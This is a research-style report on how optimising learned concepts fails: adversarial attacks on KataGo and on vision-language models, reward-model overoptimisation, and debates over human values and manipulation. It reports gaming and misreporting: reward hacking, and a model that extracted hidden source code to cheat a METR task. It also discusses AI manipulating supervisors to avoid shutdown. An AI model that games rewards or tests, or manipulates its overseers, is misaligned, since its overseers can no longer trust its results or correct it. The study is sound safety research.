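The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its learned concept of a winning position is a neural network that estimates each player's chance of winning, and it uses these estimates to search through possible moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program purely to beat KataGo.

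The attacker used a simple strategy to win. It lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing well above human level, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The attacker is not good at Go in general. A member of the team, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

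One proposed explanation is that the network determines whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, which works for branching groups but goes wrong when the group forms a loop. Such loops almost never matter in KataGo's games against itself, so training rarely corrected the mistake.

KataGo's developers added circular positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a network with a different architecture. The defences often stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on circular positions, 81% against the one trained in repeated rounds, and 78% against the new architecture. Most of the new attacks were variations on the circular group.

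Worst-case training was held to a much harder standard in Go than in pictures. Santurkar and colleagues asked only that a search for high scores produce recognisable objects, while Wang and Tseng asked that no opponent be able to find a losing mistake. Adversarially trained image classifiers fail that harder standard too, so it would be too quick to conclude that worst-case training works for pictures and fails for Go. In Go, an error can also survive a great deal of search. KataGo evaluates the positions its search reaches with the same faulty concept, so extra search makes up for the mistake only if it reaches the actual capture.

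### Vision and multimodal models since 2025

Most of these experiments used older networks. Current models learn from far more data, and many handle both text and pictures, but published attacks on them have continued to work. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, slightly altered the pixels of one picture so that several freely available models would represent it like a second picture. They then showed the altered picture to commercial models they could not inspect. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 described content from the second picture in more than 90% of cases, as judged by another language model.

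A follow-up by the same group, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), reported attack success rates of 100% on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0. All three have since had successors, so these figures don't describe today's best models. They suggest that general progress had not solved the problem by then, and that models with broadly similar abilities can differ a lot in how vulnerable they are.

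The attack carried over from open models to closed ones, so the errors can't have been peculiar to one network. That seems to conflict with the metamer results, but the successful alterations were not arbitrary noise. Li and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks failed when the altered pixels had no clear content, and their own attack succeeded by adding faint details of objects in the second picture. Different models may therefore all be too sensitive to faint traces of real objects, while each also has errors of its own. Checking one model against another would help more with the errors unique to each model than with the sensitivity they share.

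Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report encouraging results in *Double Visual Defense*. They applied adversarial training from the start to a model that learns from web-scale collections of pictures and captions, and again when they taught a language model to use it. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet was about 20 percentage points higher than for the best earlier models of this type, and the resulting system also described ordinary pictures with fewer invented details. The loss of ordinary accuracy in the 2019 networks may therefore be partly due to scale and data.

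Extra reasoning may help too. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1 models usually resisted attacks better when they had longer to reason, including on pictures altered to fool vision models. But those pictures had been optimised against other models, and pictures optimised against the reasoning model itself would be a harder test.

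### Where the search is allowed to go

Instead of changing the learned concept, as worst-case training does, the other way to get harmless results is to restrict the search. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) did this a year after the fooling pictures, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. They again maximised the scores of an ordinary classifier with no adversarial training, but this time the search could only adjust the inputs of a separate network that had learned to produce natural-looking pictures, not the pixels themselves. The highest-scoring results were recognisable, and many were fairly realistic.

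Fort and Whitaker (2025) needed no such generator in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They used CLIP, a standard network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to full resolution at 224 by 224 pixels. Adjusting all the layers at once produced recognisable scenes, whereas the usual method of adjusting pixels directly produces high-scoring noise for the same network and captions. The search could still have produced noise, since the finest layer alone can produce any picture, but it reached a sensible picture first.

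So an unrecognisable result may reflect how the search moves as much as it reflects the concept. The good results are also less secure than they look. If the noise scores slightly higher than the sensible scene, a search thorough enough to find the true maximum would still return the noise.

Some image generators let the user decide how hard to push. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) steer a generator with a classifier, so that it produces a picture x roughly in proportion to

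p(x) · p(y | x)^γ

where p(x) is how probable the picture is under the generator, p(y | x) is the classifier's confidence in the label y, and γ is the strength of the steering. At γ = 1, this gives typical pictures with that label. As γ grows, it approaches the pure search for confidence that produced the fooling pictures.

Suppose that fooling pictures are a trillion times less probable under the generator than ordinary pictures of the object, and that the classifier gives them 99.99% confidence, compared with 90% for the ordinary ones. Each unit of γ then multiplies the odds of a fooling picture by only 1.11, and γ would have to reach about 260 before the two were equally common. Dhariwal and Nichol used values of roughly 1 to 10. But this protection depends on confidence being capped at 100%. If the steering used an uncapped score, and fooling pictures scored 10 points higher on a logarithmic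 scale, a γ of 2.8 would be enough. These calculations are this report's own.

Confining the search to realistic inputs helps only if the learned concept is right about those inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Spheres* on an artificial problem where they knew exactly which inputs were realistic. Each input was a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere it was on. Trained networks made no mistakes on millions of random points, but a search restricted to the spheres still found points they got wrong.

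*Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a person would not need a million points to notice that all the distances are either 1 or 1.3. The network had learned a boundary that was right almost everywhere without learning this simple rule. The geometry makes its rare errors easy to reach. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the error rate limits how far points are, on average, from the nearest error. With one error in a million on the inner sphere, the average distance is at most about 0.21. That is less than the gap between the two spheres, and much less than the typical distance of about 1.4 between two random points on the inner sphere.

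KataGo's errors about circular groups are of the same sort, since every such group arises through legal moves on an ordinary board. For pictures, designers have no exact rule for what is realistic, so they have to use a learned model of it. A stronger search can then look for inputs that this model wrongly accepts as natural and the classifier wrongly accepts as a face.

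## What happens when learned models of human approval are optimised

Chatbot developers routinely run a similar search, with human approval as the learned concept. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model, usually a language model with an added output for a single number. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to predict the raters' choices:

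P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point above B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

The result is a learned concept of what raters approve of. It also covers answers no rater has seen, but it is fairly rough. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters on human ratings. On new pairs of answers, the models agreed with the raters 66–71% of the time for summaries and 67–69% for chatbot replies, compared with 50% for guessing. This is far below the 99.9% agreement in the earlier examples, although some of the shortfall is probably unavoidable because raters disagree with one another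 about close pairs.

### Quality rises, then falls

Measuring how real quality changes as an optimiser pushes up such a score would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human raters. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The gold score represents the human concept, and the proxy score represents the learned concept.

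They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy score, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, in nats, between the optimised model and the original. The average gold score, counted from its starting level, followed these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

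reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. The best-of-N formula has stronger support, because they chose it using at most 1,000 draws and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

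Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N peaks at about 1,400 draws. It still has 93% of its peak gain at 60,000 draws and would need about 200 billion to lose all of it. If β is 0.4, the peak comes at 12 draws and the gain is gone by 1,400. These figures are the author's own arithmetic. With a good proxy, best-of-N needs an impractical number of draws long before it does much damage. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

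Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. Ordinary independent noise would only slow the rise, as in the earlier normal example. But if longer answers are better throughout the training data, and the proxy therefore learns to reward length, optimisation produces answers far longer than any in the data, beyond the point where extra length helps.

According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), optimising an imperfect proxy can also make quality rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

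### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With α = 1, cutting β from a half to a third would move the peak from a distance of about 2.7 to 7.4 and raise its height from about 1.4 to 2.5.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out labels are about equally robust, whatever their size and training data. If that holds up, average error is some indication of robustness among reward models built in similar ways, though it guarantees nothing in general.

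When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which suggests that the more capable model did not find the proxy's errors sooner. That is mildly reassuring, but they tried only two sizes, and they warn that neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. A KL penalty, whose limits an earlier section described, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

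Another option is to collect fresh ratings and retrain the proxy along the way. If optimisation covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each and the same α and β throughout, the formula gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Doubling the number of stages therefore always adds the same gain, so going from one proxy to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same diminishing gains in practice.

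How much the proxy learns from each rating may matter more. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 training steps of each update. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgement of which answer is better.

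### The gold model is also a model

An example from Gao and colleagues shows a weakness of their design. They asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by the proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and its gold score was 0.55. The pothole answer therefore had the highest gold score of the three, though most people would surely pick the sponge.

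The experiment therefore measures how one model's judgements diverge from another's. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since the experiment does not capture any difference between the labels and what people actually want. The two models may also share errors because they are built alike, in which case the gold score would understate the damage. The curve is good evidence about how a small network's copy of a bigger network's judgements fails under optimisation, but weaker evidence about where real human approval would peak, and weaker still about human welfare.

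### Staying where score and goal agree

A proxy can fit its training data well and still lead to a very bad policy (a way of choosing actions). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The paper calls a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

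In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys in ordinary traffic. When the cars are optimised for average speed, they block the slip roads so that motorway traffic can move freely, and the drivers stuck behind them wait indefinitely. Ordinary data contained almost no examples of this behaviour, so it hardly affected the correlation.

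Laidlaw and colleagues also prove when this cannot happen. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The χ² divergence is the average of w² minus 1, where w is again the factor by which optimisation multiplies a case's probability. The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². The remainder can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that Huang and colleagues used to derive their √N. Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from true reward.

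For best-of-N with normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.7 standard deviations, with around 10 draws. Past about 57 draws, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. With a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee lasts until about 1,000 draws, or 10 bits. These figures are all the author's own arithmetic. Many proxies will keep working far beyond these limits.

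Laidlaw and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward, based on the policy's χ² divergence from the base policy. They recommend measuring this divergence over the situations the policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in each. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but it can still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, measuring the divergence over actions alone is equivalent.

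The table gives true reward (higher is better) in four of their environments. The "Best penalty" column shows the best result from any of the penalties they tried.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimised with no penalty | Best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
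| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

The penalties prevented the disaster in every case. With them, policies achieved around 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about a fifth in the epidemic task, where the best policies are presumably further from the base policy. These results somewhat overstate what a designer could expect, because each uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure.

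Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward for the chatbot. They didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too, which is another reason to be careful with the word "gold".

### Why several reward models are only partly better than one

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training 25 reward models of each size for each task. They started with five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining (the initial training on general text), then fine-tuned each one five times on the ratings.

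All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs of answers. But when one model picked the best of several answers, the others rated its choice lower than it did, especially models with a different pretraining seed. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further.

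Combining five reward models worked better than using one, and worked best when all five had different pretraining seeds. But some errors survived because all five made them. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for overall quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half shared by all the models and half independent. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.505. Averaging never removes the shared half, and an optimiser aiming at the average can exploit it as easily as before. Checking for disagreement between the models doesn't help with this half either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates these shared errors from harmless offsets that apply equally to every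 answer to a prompt.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was more optimistic. Combining the reward models' scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest one, removed all visible overoptimisation from best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to achieve this. But the labels came from a gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human ratings. Their test seems closer to practice, because every reward model trained on human raters' choices can pick up the raters' habits.

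### Measurements from 2026

The same rise and fall appears with newer models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, judged which criteria each answer met, and its score was the reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers on a separate benchmark.

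On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Narrow training might explain part of the fall, because the benchmark questions differed from the training questions, but it doesn't explain why the weaker judge's scores for the same answers kept rising.

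Yang and colleagues then left out a random share of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would earn a reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, scores on science questions still fell, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-N reached grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

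They explain this with a simple model in which the quality of every possible answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the limit on KL divergence, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most about 2pM are relevant, and the best possible choice is the top one. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests that developers should increase K with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger K brings no further guaranteed gain and gives the proxy's errors more opportunity to affect the result.

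This model leaves out the reason reward models are useful, which is that they can apply what they learn about one answer to others. The fraction p is a crude substitute for that. The measured growth is better evidence than the derivation, and it suggests that more ratings of the same kind raise the peak very slowly.

The new experiments show that the peak hadn't disappeared, at least for small open models with other models as judges. Their tasks, judges and training methods differ from those of the 2022 experiment, so comparing the results can't establish how far the peak has moved.

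A related problem is that models can exploit tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. This is only weak evidence of a mismatch between machine and human concepts. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, which it could have done even if it understood exactly what the testers wanted. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

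### When the raters are wrong

A reward model could predict raters perfectly and still be a bad target. Let U be the real value of an answer, J the score that raters would give it, and V the reward model's score. Then

V − U = (V − J) + (J − U)

The first bracket is the error in learning people's judgements, and the second is the error in the judgements themselves. More ratings, larger reward models and ensembles can reduce the first but not the second. Experiments with a gold model measure only the first.

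Yudkowsky argues that the second error is deadly. Raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so the best predictor of their ratings also learns those mistakes. An AI that maximises the predictor's output will look for cases where people mistakenly give high scores. Better training data of the same kind only makes the predictor reproduce the mistakes more accurately.

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one speaker asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that it wouldn't be, as long as it is approximately right everywhere, which agrees with the 2δ bound proved earlier. The second speaker worries instead that ratings are wildly wrong in many situations.

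The first speaker then offers a counterexample. At 20, they tried to maximise the number of pages they read each day and ended up reading lighter books, which seems to be a failure of approximation. But the case fits the bound, because page count is a very poor measure of the value of light books. It also shows that large errors can occur in ordinary situations.

Training can make raters' mistakes more common. When people rate an AI's own answers, they penalise the misleading ones they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training selects for answers that mislead without being caught. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. People could instead rate a fixed set of descriptions, which would remove this pressure while the ratings are collected. The pressure returns when an optimiser starts searching for answers that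 the resulting reward model overrates.

The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart in practice. The overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found might arise because raters like length too much, or because raters like a moderate amount of detail and the reward model extended that preference too far. Showing the optimised summaries to the same raters would help distinguish these explanations. If the raters dislike the summaries, the reward model has learned their judgement wrongly. If they approve but people with more time or expertise don't, the error is probably in the raters' judgement.

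Excessive length is a predictable mistake, which makes it an obvious one to try to correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction for length. It changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. This is one correction in one setting, but it suggests that removing a known bias can leave many others to exploit.

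Some mistakes are also hard to correct because it isn't clear what the right answer would be. The second speaker in the dialogue describes a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. Suppose a change to the park makes the rides 10 points more enjoyable and the queues 10 points less enjoyable. If visitors rate the day from memory, their rating rises by 4 points, but their average enjoyment over the hours they spent there falls by 9. An optimiser trained on the ratings would make the change, and whether that is a mistake depends on how much the memory of a day matters compared with the day itself.

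## When the human concept gives no clear answer

In the example of the day at the theme park, people may have no settled view of which outcome is better. The mechanisms described so far depend on there being such a view, because they involve comparing a learned score V(x) with a human value U(x). If U(x) has no definite value, the mismatch between V(x) and U(x) has no definite value either.

### Theories that agree until the extremes

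Which country is happiest depends on how happiness is measured. The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) compares four measures in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Australia does very well when the measure is a low rate of depression, and African countries lead when people say how meaningful their lives are. Happiness still seems real, because everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

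Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happiness" from clear cases like these, where all its ingredients occur together. The cases don't determine which ingredient the word refers to. One child may end up with a concept based mostly on life satisfaction, and another with one based mostly on positive emotion. They could agree on 99.9% of questions and not notice the difference until someone asks them to compare Finland with Costa Rica. Some commenters suggested principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single measure capturing the most variation in several others. Another commenter answered that this would help if the ingredients were all measurements of one underlying thing, but that it can't determine which ingredient matters more.

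This kind of disagreement is mild. Suppose two people's concepts of happiness are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99. The author calculates that they agree about which of two random lives is happier about 95% of the time. The happiest of a million lives by one person's concept is, on average, 4.86 standard deviations above the mean by that concept and 4.81 by the other person's. They may well choose different lives as the happiest, but each would be delighted with the other's choice.

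Alexander thinks the problem is worse for morality. Utilitarianism, religious ethics and rule-based ethics all support giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. But in his deliberately silly examples, utilitarianism leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious ethics leads to everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Religious believers would find the universe of rats abominable, not second best. He therefore doubts his own metaphor of tails coming apart and offers a railway map instead, on which several lines share track for many stations and then end on opposite sides of the region.

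A small model, with the author's own numbers, shows how two theories can agree so well and end so far apart. Let t be something that both theories value, and let s be something that one theory values and the other dislikes:

A = t + s and B = t − s

Suppose one group of people scores outcomes by A = t + s and another by B = t − s. In ordinary life, t and s vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. A and B then correlate at 0.995 and rank about 97% of random pairs of outcomes the same way. But if an optimiser can raise t to at most 10 and move s anywhere between −100 and 100, maximising A gives an outcome that scores 110 by A and −90 by B. This can happen even if the optimiser has copied A perfectly, because the two groups disagreed about s before anyone built it.

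One person's moral intuitions can split in the same way. Alexander says he wants to follow all the lines at once, so every destination beyond the shared track seems wrong to him. He thinks utilitarianism works well enough while creating and destroying people is hard. If it became easy, he says, the theory would divide into a version that favours creating more people and one that opposes creating any, and he finds both awful.

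He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, extreme cases have right answers, and an AI should simply act on them. Designers would still face much the same practical problem, because they would have only human judgements to train on, and those judgements would still give no clear answer in extreme cases.

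### Two meanings of "human values"

A system that learns "human values" could be learning one of two quite different things. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made this distinction in a comment on *Alignment By Default*. The first is the set of values that an ideal philosopher would define after very long reflection. Byrnes doubts that this is much of a natural abstraction, since he could look at ten examples of it and still not recognise it.

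"Human values" can also mean whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A system trained on human language will learn this meaning whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. But Byrnes calls it a horrific mess of contradictions. He expects that an AI maximising "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video would produce showy displays of virtue and group loyalty, and do little to make the world better.

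This matters for alignment by default because feedback would most likely select the concept in common use. Even if an AI learned that concept perfectly, few people would want the AI to maximise it. Designers would presumably prefer the philosopher's version, but nobody can supply examples of it. Wentworth replied that he has doubts about values for the same reasons.

Byrnes still saw a good idea in the post. He thinks designers should aim an AI at abstract concepts, such as advancing human flourishing, but also need ways to detect when a concept has broken down because the situation is too unlike the training data.

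### Counsel and manipulation

Building an AI that helps people get whatever they want, to avoid deciding what is good, is difficult because a capable AI can change what people want. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has found a principled line between changing someone's goals in a good way (counsel) and in a bad way (manipulation). Corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off, depends on the same line, because an AI can defeat an off switch by talking its supervisor out of pressing it as well as by disconnecting it.

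Byrnes has in mind an AI with two motives. One resembles sympathy, a desire for people to feel pleasure. The other resembles a conscience, a desire to follow social norms and respect people's preferences. The second motive should stop the AI from strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. But the AI could shift the norms a little at a time until they permitted something similar, without ever breaking the norms in force at the time. A firm concept of manipulation would rule this out, so he looked for one.

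He thinks people draw the line using an intuitive picture of free will, in which a person's wants come from a self whose choices have no earlier cause. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, people using this picture trace the action to Bob's will and treat the other person as his instrument. People also choose the word partly by whether they like the result. People who become good at changing others' minds tend to describe what they do as inspiration or leadership.

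A person's wants have earlier causes, including hormones, upbringing and the last conversation. The better a system can predict how each possible remark would change those wants, the less sense it makes to single out some of the resulting choices as truly the person's own. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where it is meaningless to talk about letting the pile express itself. A sufficiently accurate learner may therefore find nothing in the world that matches the human distinction between choices that are a person's own and those that aren't.

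Such a system could still learn the concept as a fact about how people talk. A language model can probably predict quite well which conversations people would call manipulative. But an optimiser constrained only by this prediction would look for ways of changing minds that people would call counsel rather than manipulation. Byrnes also doubts that the folk concept would much influence the system's plans. For example, the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could still calculate routes to it for NASA because the calculations wouldn't use that intuition.

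He considers several more precise tests and finds a problem with each.

| Possible sign of manipulation | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| The person's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing | Plain true facts can also change what people want |
| The AI moves the person away from what they would conclude after ideal reflection | Ideal reflection may have no definite result, and he knows of no way to train his kind of AI to care about it |
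| The person no longer pursues goals in clever, hard-to-predict ways | A brainwashed person can pursue an implanted goal very cleverly |
| The AI was trying to bring about a particular change in what the person wants | An AI can't explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the person understands it, and beliefs affect wants |
| The AI had an unusually large effect on the person's goals | Good advice can have a large effect too |

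The alignment researcher Max Harms offered the first test when he replied that he meant people's ultimate values, not their everyday plans. His test would let an AI mention that a shop is closed. This answers the objection for ordinary facts, but not for facts that change what someone ultimately cares about. Harms says he does worry about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts.

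A commenter objected that manipulation can be defined without reference to free will, as one agent telling another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the second agent false beliefs and lead it to act in a way that serves the first. That is a good definition of deception, and it would cover much of what people fear from a persuasive AI. It doesn't cover someone who has no false beliefs but hasn't decided what they want, which is the case Byrnes finds hardest.

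The most ambitious reply appears to be Wentworth's (others in the discussion call its author John). It assumes that general intelligence works by splitting problems into smaller ones and giving each to another copy of the same problem-solver. A copy could often do better on its own part by taking over the others and making them work on it too. A mind whose parts did this constantly would fail at anything complicated. So any powerful intelligence must have some way of keeping its parts from manipulating one another, and perhaps there is one natural way to do it, which people already use without being able to describe it. The author admits that this argument doesn't show what the method is.

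Byrnes answered that people don't have separate modules of this kind. Someone drying a wet sweater before going out still wants to look nice, and so rejects a dryer setting that would shrink it. The other side replied that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another participant thought that, however the brain is organised, it still needed explaining why a person who needs to buy food might set a reminder but wouldn't seriously consider vomiting to be hungrier at the shop.

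The argument makes it plausible that minds converge on some rule against interference between their own parts, but it is less clear that the rule would carry over to people. The parts of a mind serve a larger goal, and interference is bad because it makes that goal harder to reach. People who are still working out what they want have no such goal to judge interference by. Discussing a different proposal, Byrnes similarly points out that an AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect its goal, because losing it would mean fewer paperclips, and has no interest in discovering what it really wants.

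Other commenters accepted that the line is blurred but thought that a rough one would do. Users could tell an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases to them. The resulting future might not be the one they most wanted, but they would like it a great deal. A sceptic imagined an AI that also wanted as many pink ponies as possible. It would search for forms of persuasion that its users didn't object to at the time, even if the same people would call the plan manipulation if they read about it today. The first commenter replied that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to do so. That is a fair answer if the AI puts the instruction above its other aims, but Byrnes's design builds in a second strong motive.

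### Whether there is a true target

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner doubts that U exists even in principle. In his five-post series *Reducing Goodhart*, he argues that nobody has a set of true values stored in their brain. Anyone inferring a person's values must decide which physical system counts as the person, which circumstances to observe them in, how to resolve their contradictions and how to extend the result to new situations. Different decisions can lead to very different values, and Steiner thinks no single way of making them is privileged. He therefore wants a version of Goodhart's law that deals with conflicts between reasonable ways of modelling people, rather than one that measures an AI against a fixed standard.

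He still finds the usual version useful. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he says that the familiar examples mostly involve people who are simply wrong about what optimising a proxy will do, and that it works well to assume people have true values in those cases. Most of the experiments described earlier are of this kind. People might disagree about what the ideal picture of a starfish looks like, but no reasonable account of "starfish" includes the patterns that fooled the image classifier, so the concept's vagueness doesn't excuse the error.

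One commenter thought that preferences could vary between environments and still be coherent within each. A person might choose apples in the Stone Age and Doritos today, for example. Steiner answered that a choice between an apple and Doritos is only behaviour from which others infer a preference, and that human behaviour doesn't fit a neat set of preferences even within one environment. Another commenter argued that Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer, and that if values don't exist, the problem gets worse. Goodhart's law already causes trouble when there is a definite target. That seems right, so Steiner's view shouldn't reassure designers much.

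Wentworth thinks that people who call values messy are often describing their own understanding. As a student he argued with his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology is inherently messy, and he now thinks he was completely wrong. The value of a nail also looks complicated, but competitive markets and makers' reputations reliably lead to good nails, and economists can describe the mechanism in clean mathematics. He thinks the boundary between a person's real values and their biases will look messy until someone finds the right way to describe it. If many clever people with strong incentives failed to find such a description, he says, that would be good evidence that the mess is real. But he thinks the skill is so rare that today's failures are only weak evidence.

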